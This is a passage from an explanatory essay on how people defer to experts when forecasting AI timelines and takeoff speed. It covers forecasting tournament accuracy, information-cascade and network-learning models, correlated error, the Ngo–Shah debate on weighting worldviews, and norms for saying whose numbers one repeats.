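Christiano's 8 per cent for the Olympiad was close to the specialists' figure, while Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was about seven times the superforecasters'. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for trusting Yudkowsky over a typical superforecaster than for trusting him over Christiano. But it is only one question, and Yudkowsky didn't give probabilities for the other 37.

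The specialists' better results on AI don't necessarily show that they understood the subject better. Specialists also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may simply expect more from the technologies they work on, which would make their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' only when progress is fast.

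Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

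The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run dangers, including the danger from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, so anyone who deferred only to the most accurate forecasters would still have to choose among very different opinions.

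This doesn't refute the argument that good calibration over three years should help with forecasts over thirty. The institute measured whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about long-run risk, but it can't yet measure whether those views are right. The accuracy scores also combined questions on AI with questions on climate, energy and weapons, so a forecaster who was unusually good on AI but poor on hydrogen prices would have had an average score. With only a handful of resolved AI questions, it would be hard to tell such a person from someone who was generally optimistic about AI and got lucky.

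Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

Experts have apparently continued to underestimate AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert's underestimate was substantial. If so, people who defer to the median expert on timelines should probably expect AI somewhat sooner than that expert does. They can't make a similar correction for takeoff speed, because nobody knows whether experts overestimate or underestimate it.

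More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, which resolves to yes if Nick Bostrom says that it does. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the specialists at 9 per cent.

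## Can deference in a small field produce an information cascade?

Economists have shown that sensible people can agree on something false even when most of them have evidence against it. This happens in an information cascade, where people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. A cascade could mislead people who can't check forecasts of takeoff speed and rely on agreement instead. For example, they may trust a forecast of slow takeoff because most people who have studied the question expect it, and it seems unlikely that all of them have made the same mistake.

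### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour, such as planting a new kind of corn. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, about whether the behaviour is worthwhile. Each can also see what everyone before them chose, but not their signals.

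Suppose people take turns saying whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow. Both are equally likely at the start, and each person's signal is right 70 per cent of the time.

The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

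Ana is third in line. If the first two people disagreed, their choices cancel out, and she follows her own signal as the first person did. If both said "fast", she should say "fast" too, even if her own signal points to slow. In that case her signal cancels out the first person's, which leaves only the second person's choice. His choice is weak evidence because he might have tossed a coin, but someone who has just heard "fast" will repeat it 85 per cent of the time if takeoff will be fast and 65 per cent if it will be slow. Ana should therefore be about 57 per cent sure of a fast takeoff.

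The fourth person knows that Ana would have said "fast" whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he says "fast" too. Everyone after him does the same, and the thousandth person is still relying on the first two people's choices, as Ana did.

The first two people start a correct cascade 59.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 19.5 per cent of the time. The other 21 per cent of the time they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two people. About 25 per cent of cascades are therefore wrong (19.5 / 79). One person relying on their own signal would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a thousand people watching one another do only slightly better than one person alone. Eleven people who shared their signals and went with the majority would be wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

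Tossing a coin to settle ties affects the error rate somewhat. If people followed their own signal instead, about 16 per cent of cascades would be wrong. The error rate is higher when signals are weaker. When each signal is barely better than a guess, almost half of cascades are wrong, but one still forms within ten people more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an extreme example with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people initially think there is a 51 per cent chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Ninety-nine of them then get a signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's choice, so she goes by the 51 per cent and picks A. Everyone else does the same, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.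 The second person made the best choice she could for herself, but her choice did not reveal her signal, which the 98 people after her needed. Banerjee found that people might all agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a better-informed leader can also leave the group worse off. Suppose the first person's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time. The second person should always copy the first, and so should everyone after, so the whole group is right 71 per cent of the time. If the first person's signal were right only 69 per cent of the time, the second person would follow their own signal. Later people could then learn from both choices, and the group would end up right about 80 per cent of the time.

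### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people behave this way. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". They picked an urn at random without telling the participants which. Six people each saw one ball from it in private, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and Anderson and Holt paid those who guessed correctly. The draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73 per cent).

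People in the experiment usually followed others against their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should. Someone who goes by their own ball instead loses a little accuracy but gives everyone later in line something to learn from.

The participants also knew what was in both urns, so they knew exactly how strong the evidence from each ball was. Nobody knows this about a person's evidence on takeoff. The experiment makes cascades believable, but its 73 per cent figure doesn't apply to a debate held in essays.

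Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others' reports. Substantial cascades formed in that version too. It is closer to the situation of a researcher who might lose a grant or colleagues' respect by disagreeing, and who may say "slow takeoff" in public without being convinced of it.

### Double counting

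A cascade makes people overconfident when they treat the followers' views as independent evidence. An onlooker who understands how the cascade formed can avoid this mistake. In the example with 70 per cent signals, that onlooker should be 75 per cent sure that the prevailing view is right, whether three people hold it or three thousand.

Suppose a researcher finds evidence that is three times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it will be slow. Someone who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Now suppose the researcher persuades nine friends, and the same person hears "fast" from all ten. If the person treats each report as separate evidence, the odds become 3^10 to 1, or 59,049 to 1, which is more than 99.99 per cent, although the evidence still justifies only 75 per cent.

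The mistake in this example requires only that people pass on a view without saying where they got it. Nobody had to ignore a signal, and it doesn't matter who spoke first. *Dangers of deference*, an essay from 2022, argues that a group whose members defer a lot will count the same evidence two, three or four times in this way. It also argues that the problem grows when people choose whom to trust by how many others already trust that person.

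### Correlated error

Forecasts can share a flaw even if the forecasters didn't copy each other. The correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. If n forecasts are equally good and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth | 1,000 forecasts are worth |
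|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A hundred forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as two independent ones, and adding more would never make them more informative than two. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between forecasters but not the error they share. If each forecast is typically off by ten years, the average of a hundred would be off by about one year if they were independent, but by about seven with a correlation of 0.5.

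Takeoff forecasts could easily share errors. Everyone who runs Davidson's model with their own inputs uses the same structure, and two people who have never met may both rely on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. But nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. This can't be calculated from the forecasts alone, because close agreement could also mean that everyone is right.

Ngo pointed out in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that errors can also be correlated across questions. Someone who takes a date, a takeoff speed and a chance of catastrophe from the same thinker may get all three wrong because of a single mistake. Ngo thought this could happen in so many ways that people need to understand an expert's reasons as well as the numbers.

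### One person whom everyone hears

In the cascade model each person speaks once, but people in a small field keep talking, and their views move closer together. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a simple version of this. Everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, which may be wrong but isn't systematically too high or too low. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, which can include their own. They don't correct for the same opinion reaching them through several people.

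Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same estimate, which is a weighted average of all the starting estimates. A person's influence is their weight in that average. Golub and Jackson proved that a large group reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Suppose takeoff will last six years, and a thousand people estimate its length. Their errors cancel out, so their average estimate is correct. One famous thinker expects takeoff to last a day. In each round of revision, the thousand give his estimate 10 per cent of the weight and one another's the rest, while he gives theirs 10 per cent and his own 90. After one round, their average is 5.4 years and his estimate is about seven months. Eventually they all settle on three years.

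Nobody else ever gives the thinker more than a tenth of the weight, but he has half of all the influence because the others count his opinion again in every round, both directly and through each other. If the thousand had counted it only once, they would have stopped at 5.4 years instead of three. Even a million people would settle on three years. If the thinker never changed his mind, everybody would end up expecting a takeoff of one day.

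Everyone in this example is sincere, and each round of averaging looks like reasonable modesty. Golub and Jackson found the same problem when a small group of people gets some attention from everybody, even indirectly. A newcomer who has never read Yudkowsky or Christiano may still get much of their own opinion on takeoff from people who have. Golub and Jackson also noted that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it is right.

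Newcomers often start with no opinion, and *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to include them. An informed person's estimate counts for more if it reaches a large part of the network before anyone else's. The group's final view may reflect only a fraction of the evidence its members started with, even in a network that would otherwise have combined all of it. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2015, before seeing any detailed criticism of fast takeoff, was in roughly the position of these newcomers.

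*Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2010) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. People in its model also average one another's views in a simple way, yet they learn the truth, even if the most persuasive of them are the least informed. The main difference from Golub and Jackson's model is that they keep receiving new evidence. Each new AI system gives people some evidence about timelines, because it shows something about the pace of progress. They get very little about takeoff speed, because both sides expected the steady progress of recent years, so Golub and Jackson's model is probably closer to the takeoff debate. However, their model assumes that people never change how much they trust one another, and real readers do change this.

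### Do views on takeoff fit the cascade model?

Some features of the takeoff debate match the model well. Respondents to Clarke's survey named a few people far more often than anyone else, although he asked about timelines rather than takeoff speed. People rarely say where they got their view, so a listener can't tell who is deferring and who reached the view independently.

Feedback is also missing, since nobody has had a public signal about how long a takeoff lasts, and in the model even a little feedback helps a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional extra signals that everyone can see. If signals are right 75 per cent of the time and no public signal ever arrives, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98 per cent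 with ten.

People often reduce their opinion to "fast" or "slow", which makes a cascade easier to start. If everyone in the line gave an exact probability instead, no cascade could form. After two signals for "fast", a third person would say 93 per cent if her signal agreed and 70 per cent if it didn't, so everyone after her could work out her signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a similar result by Lee, who found that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. Debates about takeoff contain both labels and probabilities, so these results count against a cascade among people who publish their probabilities, but not among people who only repeat a label.

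A bigger difficulty is that people in the basic model see others' choices but not their reasons, whereas the reasons for expecting a fast or slow takeoff are public. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one where everyone can see all the earlier signals. People still follow the majority at first, but everyone sees each new signal, so enough contrary evidence eventually changes their minds. Anyone who reads *Superintelligence* and Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* is roughly in this position, while someone who knows only that many researchers have stopped expecting a fast takeoff is in the same position as Ana in the line. A cascade is therefore more plausible among casual readers than among people who write about takeoff.

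When arguments are public, people also have less private evidence to lose in a cascade. Ana may know about takeoff only from a few essays that everyone else has read too. If she copies someone who read them more carefully, the group loses very little information. A mistake in the essays could still mislead the whole group, but that would be correlated error, which seems to fit the takeoff debate better than a cascade does.

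Leading figures also disagree, as Yudkowsky and Christiano have in public for years. Someone who sees one choice for "fast" and one for "slow" goes back to relying on her own evidence. But a person who mostly meets researchers from MIRI, or mostly from Open Philanthropy, might see several identical choices in a row. Bikhchandani and colleagues developed their theory partly to explain why people in one place behave alike while people elsewhere behave differently.

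Many people moved away from fast takeoff after 2018, and Cotra has shortened her timelines at least twice. These changes don't rule out a cascade. People in a cascade keep copying each other, but in the model the copying is fragile because it rests on the first few choices, however many people join later. A public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal is enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Someone with unusually good evidence can also break a cascade by speaking late.

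Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible example from a village in New Mexico. None of its 84 growers planted hybrid corn in 1945, but 60 per cent did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949, only 3 per cent were planting it, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

The amount of evidence it took to change a common opinion helps distinguish a broken cascade from ordinary persuasion. If minor news reverses the opinion, the opinion probably rested on very little. Christiano and AI Impacts made a substantial case against fast takeoff in 2018, so the later shift looks more like persuasion, at least among those who read their arguments.

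People's private evidence would be more revealing. If each person's evidence has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer, about 70 per cent of the followers in a wrong cascade have evidence against the view they express, compared with about 30 per cent in a correct cascade. If most people's independent impressions favoured fast takeoff but most of them said they expected slow takeoff, a wrong cascade would be a good explanation. Nobody seems to have collected such data on takeoff speed, but Kokotajlo once asked a similar question about timelines.

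### Which way does deference push?

In a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo objected to people treating timelines of twenty years or more as normal and shorter ones as radical. The other person thought Kokotajlo was presenting his own view as a consensus, and worried about information cascades because hardly anyone had published a solid defence of that view. Kokotajlo denied that there was any consensus on timelines. He agreed that cascades were a big problem, but thought they were one of the main reasons people's timelines were too long.

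His evidence included a small poll in an earlier post of his, which asked readers for both their inside views and their all-things-considered views. The inside views had notably shorter timelines. He also thought that people who expected AI within fifteen years often kept quiet or were evasive about their arguments because they feared that spreading them could do harm. The public also regarded short timelines as crazier than long ones. He described the poll and people's reluctance to speak as weak evidence.

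The poll suggests that its respondents moved towards later dates when they took other people's views into account. But moving part of the way towards others is ordinary deference, and the respondents still formed their own views. They were also readers of one post who chose to answer, so they may not be representative.

The respondents can't simply have been deferring to one another equally, because this would have left their average unchanged. If three people have inside views of 2030, 2035 and 2040, and each moves halfway towards the group's average, the new average is still 2035. The respondents must have been giving extra weight to people with later dates, inside or outside the group, or overestimating how late other people's dates were. That mistake would be easy to make if people with short timelines were keeping quiet, as Kokotajlo believed.

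In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel suggested that deference might be making people more frightened of AI than they needed to be, either directly or through what he called "deference cascades". His evidence was anecdotal, and he had no equivalent of Kokotajlo's poll.

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo could both be right, since Garfinkel was writing about the danger from AI and Kokotajlo about when it would arrive. The theory of cascades can't settle either claim, because a cascade can go in either direction depending on who speaks first. Garfinkel thought catastrophe was unlikely and Kokotajlo expected AI early, and each believed that deference had moved other people away from his view. People more easily suspect a cascade behind a view they already think is wrong, so both claims need better evidence than either man had.

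Neither claim was about takeoff speed. On that question, deference could have pushed people towards fast takeoff before 2018 and away from it afterwards. Kokotajlo's pair of questions would work for takeoff speed too. If people gave fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance based on their own reading and 25 per cent after considering what others believe, deference would now be pushing them towards slow takeoff.

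## How much should one defer, and to whom?

Someone who knows that the experts may be copying one another still has to decide what to believe. Suppose Ana wants to know how likely AI is to go, within a year, from matching human professionals at every task to far surpassing them. From her own reading, she puts the chance at 10 per cent. Five specialists put it at 90, 40, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The one who says 90 is the most famous and has a reputation for overconfidence.

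### Four answers to one question

Ana could adopt the famous specialist's number, average all five numbers, discount the famous specialist's number, or rely on her own reading. The table shows the number each policy gives her and how it changes if the famous specialist or Ana becomes more confident.

| Policy | Ana's answer | If the famous specialist moves to 99% | If Ana's own reading moves to 20% |
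|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the famous specialist's number | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Average the five specialists | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Halve the famous specialist's number | 45% | 49.5% | 45% |
| Form her own view | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Whether the differences between the policies matter depends on what Ana has to decide. Suppose she can fund either an emergency plan, which helps only if takeoff is this fast, or training for regulators, which helps only if it is slower. If each would do equal good when it helps, she should choose the emergency plan only if her probability of a takeoff this fast is above 50 per cent, and only the first policy gives a probability that high. If the emergency plan would do twice as much good, the threshold falls to a third, and she should choose the plan under every policy except relying on her own reading. If it would do twenty times as much good, she should choose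 it under all four policies, so she needn't decide whom to trust.

The average is less cautious than it looks, because the famous specialist alone raises it from 27.5 to 40 per cent. The median of the five is 30 per cent. With the threshold at a third, Ana would fund the emergency plan if she used the average and the regulators if she used the median.

Halving is a crude way to correct overconfidence, because the result depends on how Ana words the question. If she halves the specialist's 90 per cent for a fast takeoff, she gets 45 per cent. If she instead halves the 10 per cent for a slower takeoff, she gets 5 per cent, which leaves 95 per cent for a fast one. Ana would do better to check the specialist's record. If 60 per cent of the events the specialist called 90 per cent likely have happened, she should use 60 per cent. But that record would have to come from predictions on other subjects,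 and the dispute over Yudkowsky's predictions showed how hard it is to compile one fairly.

If one person Ana trusts expects takeoff to last a week and another expects ten years, the average is about five years, which neither of them believes. She could instead give each forecast half of her credence and plan for both. In 2026, Toby Ord recommended something similar for AI timelines, arguing that when experts continue to disagree, people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates instead of choosing one forecast. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent range from three to a hundred years away.

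### Should your own opinion count for more?

None of the first three policies gives Ana's own reading any weight. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and writer in the effective altruism movement, defended something close to this in 2017 under the name "epistemic modesty". He thought that on virtually all questions people should adopt the views of those at least as well placed to judge, and count their own impression as one among many. If two equally good thermometers read 18 and 22 degrees, owning one of them is no reason to trust it more. On this view, someone with a thousand equally competent peers should give their own opinion about a thousandth of the weight. Lewis accepted that people would then almost never act on their own opinions when everyone else disagreed.

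Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought people should first ask whether the experts have an incentive to get the answer right. A trader who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price, so an amateur should expect share prices to be hard to beat. Yudkowsky believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Nobody could make money by correcting the bank, so he didn't think it absurd that an outsider could be right when the bank was wrong. He also suspected that people often defer because they fear seeming presumptuous.

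Yudkowsky's test gives little reason to trust a consensus on takeoff speed. Nobody profits from a correct forecast before takeoff happens, and no early results show who is wrong. But lone thinkers, including Yudkowsky and Ana, have the same problem. The test can show that the experts are unreliable without showing that Ana is any more reliable. In a LessWrong discussion about whether to trust superforecasters on AI, one commenter described a common error in which people notice that a question has no clear expert and conclude that their own view deserves much more weight.

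Modesty also requires Ana to decide who knows better than she does. A LessWrong post from March 2026, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, makes this point about timelines. Deferring to superforecasters gives weight to their record on other questions, while deferring to the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside information. Deferring to Yudkowsky gives a different answer from deferring to a typical machine-learning professor who has thought about timelines for twenty minutes. The writer had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose which forecaster to plan a career around, and concluded that no way of deferring is neutral.

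Another participant in the superforecaster discussion listed four good reasons to defer to someone:

- They have a good record on exactly the subject in question.
- They belong to a profession that selects people for being right and can check whether they are, as mathematics does.
- They regularly change your mind with arguments you can check, so you have grounds to trust the ones you can't.
- They are much cleverer than you and are being honest.

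On takeoff speed, nobody meets the first two conditions. The fourth is a weak guide because Yudkowsky and Christiano are both very clever and still disagree. Ana is left with the third, which she can use only if she reads some of the arguments herself.

### Ngo and Shah on how to set the weights

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued at length about deference in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Their examples are about the danger from AI, but their reasoning also applies to takeoff speed.

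Ngo thought that deferring on big questions is useful mainly for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact credences matter much less. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, a funder considering an AI alignment grant would still face so many larger uncertainties that correcting the error should rarely change the decision.

Shah replied that the differences can be far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. On that estimate, preventing a catastrophic pandemic would matter in only one case in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest, so the value of that work would fall ten-thousandfold. Shah put the chance of doom below 50 per cent, which reduces the value of pandemic prevention by less than half.

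Most of this gap comes from the last few percentage points. Another commenter in the thread guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95 per cent, because he gave numbers like 99.99 only on the assumption that he was never too pessimistic. At 95 per cent, the value of work on pandemics falls by a factor of 20 instead of 10,000. Anyone who defers to a number this close to certainty needs to know exactly which assumptions it depends on.

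Ngo objected that Shah was using one of Yudkowsky's beliefs and leaving out another. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky also thought money could do very little to make AI safer, so a funder who moved the whole pandemic budget to AI would be combining Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger with somebody else's optimism about reducing it. Shah answered that Yudkowsky did favour some expensive projects, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments, although he didn't expect anyone to do it.

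To show how little the weights matter, Ngo worked through a proposal for an organisation that would help Yudkowsky do more research. He assumed that its value depended on whether a few key claims behind the research were right, and that Yudkowsky gave them 90 per cent while he himself gave them 10. Deferring entirely to Yudkowsky instead of Ngo would make the organisation look nine times as valuable. But Ngo's actual proposal was to halve Yudkowsky's number for overconfidence, give it 30 per cent of the weight, and give the other 70 per cent to researchers who, for simplicity, all agreed with Ngo:

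0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Someone who treated Yudkowsky as just another researcher would get about 0.1, so the estimate of the organisation's value changes by a factor of about two across the range of views in dispute about how far to trust him.

Shah thought this was a bad way to measure value. By the same reasoning, if one person gives the supporters of deworming pills a 70 per cent chance of being right and another gives them 50 per cent, their valuations of deworming would differ by a factor of only 1.4, and hardly anything could be more than ten times better than anything else. The calculation leaves out how much good a project does if its supporters are right. Suppose deworming does twenty times as much good as cash transfers if its supporters are right, and none if they are wrong. The first person should then value it at 14 times as much as cash transfers, and the second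 at ten times as much. Their estimates are close, as Ngo's method predicts, but Shah's point was that both should think deworming is far better than cash transfers.

### Dividing resources between worldviews

Ngo then explained that he thought people should defer to whole worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs that fit together well enough to guide action, rather than combine probabilities. The person deferring would work out what each worldview recommends, then look for a compromise that follows each one on the decisions that matter most under it and the other worldviews on the rest. Yudkowsky's worldview would get a share of the time spent teaching promising new researchers, for example, but not all the money for preventing pandemics. Ngo gave this worldview 15 or 20 per cent of his own credence.

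Shah restated the proposal as a procedure in which you choose a panel of people, weight each person by how good they seem, and spend a matching share of your resources as that person advises. He called this reasonable and agreed that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. But he thought it made the weights more important than Ngo had claimed, because cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of your resources to other people's projects.

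Ngo accepted the restatement with two changes. First, he wanted the weights to depend on how well a person's past advice would have worked out. Someone might correctly predict that computing power would drive AI progress but have no useful advice because they believe individuals can't affect the future. Conversely, two people who give nanotechnology a 90 per cent and a 50 per cent chance within a decade will recommend much the same work. Second, he wanted each worldview's influence to go to the areas that matter most under that worldview, because people can't always split a decision as they split a budget.

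Shah doubted that anyone could measure the quality of past advice. He rated three possible ways to decide whom to trust, each on a ten-point scale.

| What you judge a person by | How easy it is to judge | How well it predicts useful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Their stated beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 |
| How coherent their worldview is | 3 | 2 |
| How well their past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 |

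These marks are guesses, but they show the difficulty, which is that the most informative guide is the hardest to use. Ngo disagreed most about coherence. He gave it 5 for predicting useful advice because he thought the people with the largest effects on the world usually have strong, coherent views. Shah replied that nearly everyone regarded as an expert has a coherent view, so coherence doesn't help in choosing among them. Shah's point seems right for takeoff speed, since Yudkowsky's and Christiano's accounts are both coherent and events so far haven't refuted either.

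Ngo and Shah also disagreed about the easiest case, which was whether Yudkowsky's past advice had done good. Ngo thought it clearly had, because people started technical work on AI alignment much earlier. Shah thought it had probably done more good than harm, but said several machine-learning researchers had told him they dismissed the subject because of Yudkowsky. He added that others might have taken it up without Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky's forceful style might have led people to work on the wrong problems.

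By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that deference matters more for people who have to make decisions now than for researchers, and Ngo said he had always thought so. They still disagreed about how much the weight given to each worldview matters. Shah thought that raising a worldview's share of your resources from 10 to 20 per cent was a big change. Ngo thought it would make little difference to funding for AI alignment, because in 2022 the field didn't know how to use more money. Shah pointed out that a funder's weights would also affect which fellowships newcomers attended and which laws people lobbied for.

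### What goes wrong when you average beliefs

Ngo developed his side in a later essay, whose best example is about applying to university. Under one worldview, you will probably get in but would regret going, and under another, you will almost certainly be turned down but would love it there. If you average the two answers to each question separately, you seem to have a reasonable chance of a fairly good outcome, even though applying is a waste of time under both worldviews.

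The same thing can happen with takeoff. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to work on an emergency shutdown plan that will matter only in a fast takeoff. One adviser gives fast takeoff a 90 per cent chance but thinks the plan would have only a 10 per cent chance of working in one. Another gives fast takeoff a 10 per cent chance but thinks the plan would have a 90 per cent chance of working. Both conclude that the plan has a 9 per cent chance of being needed and working. If Ana averages their answers to each question and then multiplies the averages, she gets 50 per cent for each question and 25 per cent overall, nearly three times what either adviser believes.

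One could avoid this error by averaging only the final 9 per cent figures. Ngo replied that in practice people usually average the separate answers, and that final figures are often impossible to compare. People who want to change public opinion and people who want to do technical research may have no common measure of success. A worldview that promises astronomical benefits would also dominate the average, even if it had a tiny weight.

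Ngo compared his alternative to a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to its weight. By a worldview's own standards, half a budget usually achieves more than half as much as the full budget would, because the highest priorities can be funded first. He also thought this approach would reduce pressure to agree, since people would develop and discuss their own worldviews instead of averaging everybody else's conclusions.

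One LessWrong commenter disagreed with Ngo's approach, arguing that most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things, so you can often use several of them without conflict. Where two do conflict, the commenter recommended examining them to find out which one fails there, and admitting ignorance if you can't. Ngo agreed that this is better when you have the time and ability to do it, but said his method was for people who don't.

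The method works best when Ana can divide her resources. If she gives weight to both a worldview that expects fast takeoff and one that expects slow takeoff, she can put some of her money into emergency planning and the rest into strengthening regulators. But a person who expects fast takeoff may mainly want to stop companies from building more powerful AI, while one who expects slow takeoff may want them to continue carefully. A government can't both stop a training run and let it continue, so at some point it has to decide which worldview to follow.

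### How deference goes wrong

Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished adopting someone's beliefs from following their plan. An employee at an organisation that prepares for fast takeoff may follow its plan for years without believing that takeoff will be fast. Cotton-Barratt thought organisations should openly ask for this kind of cooperation, because otherwise they tend to coordinate people by pressing them to share beliefs. If nobody says which kind of deference they want, employees can easily come to believe what was meant only as a working assumption.

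He also warned about deferring with too little contact. In his example, Sarah reads an article by Aditi and follows what she imagines Aditi would say. Even if Aditi has better judgement, she doesn't know Sarah's situation and can't correct a misreading. Many people who defer to Christiano or Yudkowsky on takeoff must be doing this, since they have read an essay or heard a summary and have never asked either man a question.

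Cotton-Barratt recommended deferring to a teacher when you start learning an established subject, as long as you stay curious about why the teacher is right. He wasn't sure this advice suited subjects where people haven't yet agreed on what counts as progress, and AI takeoff seems to be one of them.

A borrowed opinion comes without the reasons for it. Someone who has only heard that Christiano expects a slow takeoff won't know whether a sudden improvement in AI at mathematics counts against his view. Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* adds that people who plan to defer anyway have less reason to look for new evidence. And if a prominent thinker exaggerates or conceals a view for public relations, followers may sincerely adopt the public version.

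Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), which treats deference as unavoidable and suggests ways to do it better. One is to look for signs that you are already deferring, such as thinking of a particular person whenever the idea comes up, feeling nervous about saying the opposite, or being unable to recall the arguments or what would change your mind.

If someone challenges a view you have borrowed, Benson-Tilsen recommends telling them to argue with the person you got it from. You should still be able to say what would make you stop trusting that person. Benson-Tilsen couldn't easily follow a technical dispute about whether covid leaked from a laboratory, but he would change his mind if he saw evidence that his chosen expert had made obvious mistakes before. Similarly, Ana can't judge every step of Davidson's takeoff model, but she would trust it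 less if an important input turned out to be wrong.

He also suggests arguing from things you can judge for yourself wherever possible. If Ana wants AI companies to report serious accidents, she doesn't need an opinion on takeoff speed, because reports would be useful in a slow takeoff and might give some warning of a fast one.

### Saying whose number it is

Much of the harm comes from people repeating other people's numbers as though they had worked them out themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke asked people to name their source and say how they had used it, and to ask others how they had reached their numbers. He gave three examples of what someone might say. The first person has put their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. The second defers to Cotra, who appears to have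 thought about the question more than anyone else. The third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to.

A listener can tell from each statement how much evidence is behind the number. The first adds new information only about the model's inputs, the second adds only a judgement about Cotra, and the third adds nothing about timelines. Most conversations would improve if more people said the third.

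*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends giving your independent impression as well as your all-things-considered view. On takeoff, Ana might say, "I get 10 per cent from my own reading, but I act on 40, the average of five specialists. The famous one is at 90." A listener who thinks the famous specialist is badly overconfident can then recalculate the average without that number.

A participant in the 2026 discussion of Ord's essay used a less precise version of this norm. They gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. In a footnote, they explained that they usually state probabilities close to the view they hold before deferring, to avoid "deference cascades". After deferring, their range was a bit wider and their median later.

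A figure between someone's independent view and their view after deferring to others is more useful than the latter alone, but listeners can't recover either view exactly from it. The participant found it hard to separate the two views because their opinions had come from talking to many people. Even in a careful report that gives both numbers, each may therefore contain some deference, and people should probably treat the independent number as a rough estimate.

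A person who follows these norms and says "I'm deferring" may look less impressive than one who repeats the same opinion as their own. Benson-Tilsen thought listeners should make the admission easier by treating it as respectable. He ranked investigating a question and publishing the answer as best, and deferring while pretending not to as worst. He also admitted that he had mentored many newcomers to AI safety who went around workshops asking established people what was important, and had never found a way to make them see that they were picking up a consensus.

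### What an independent view costs

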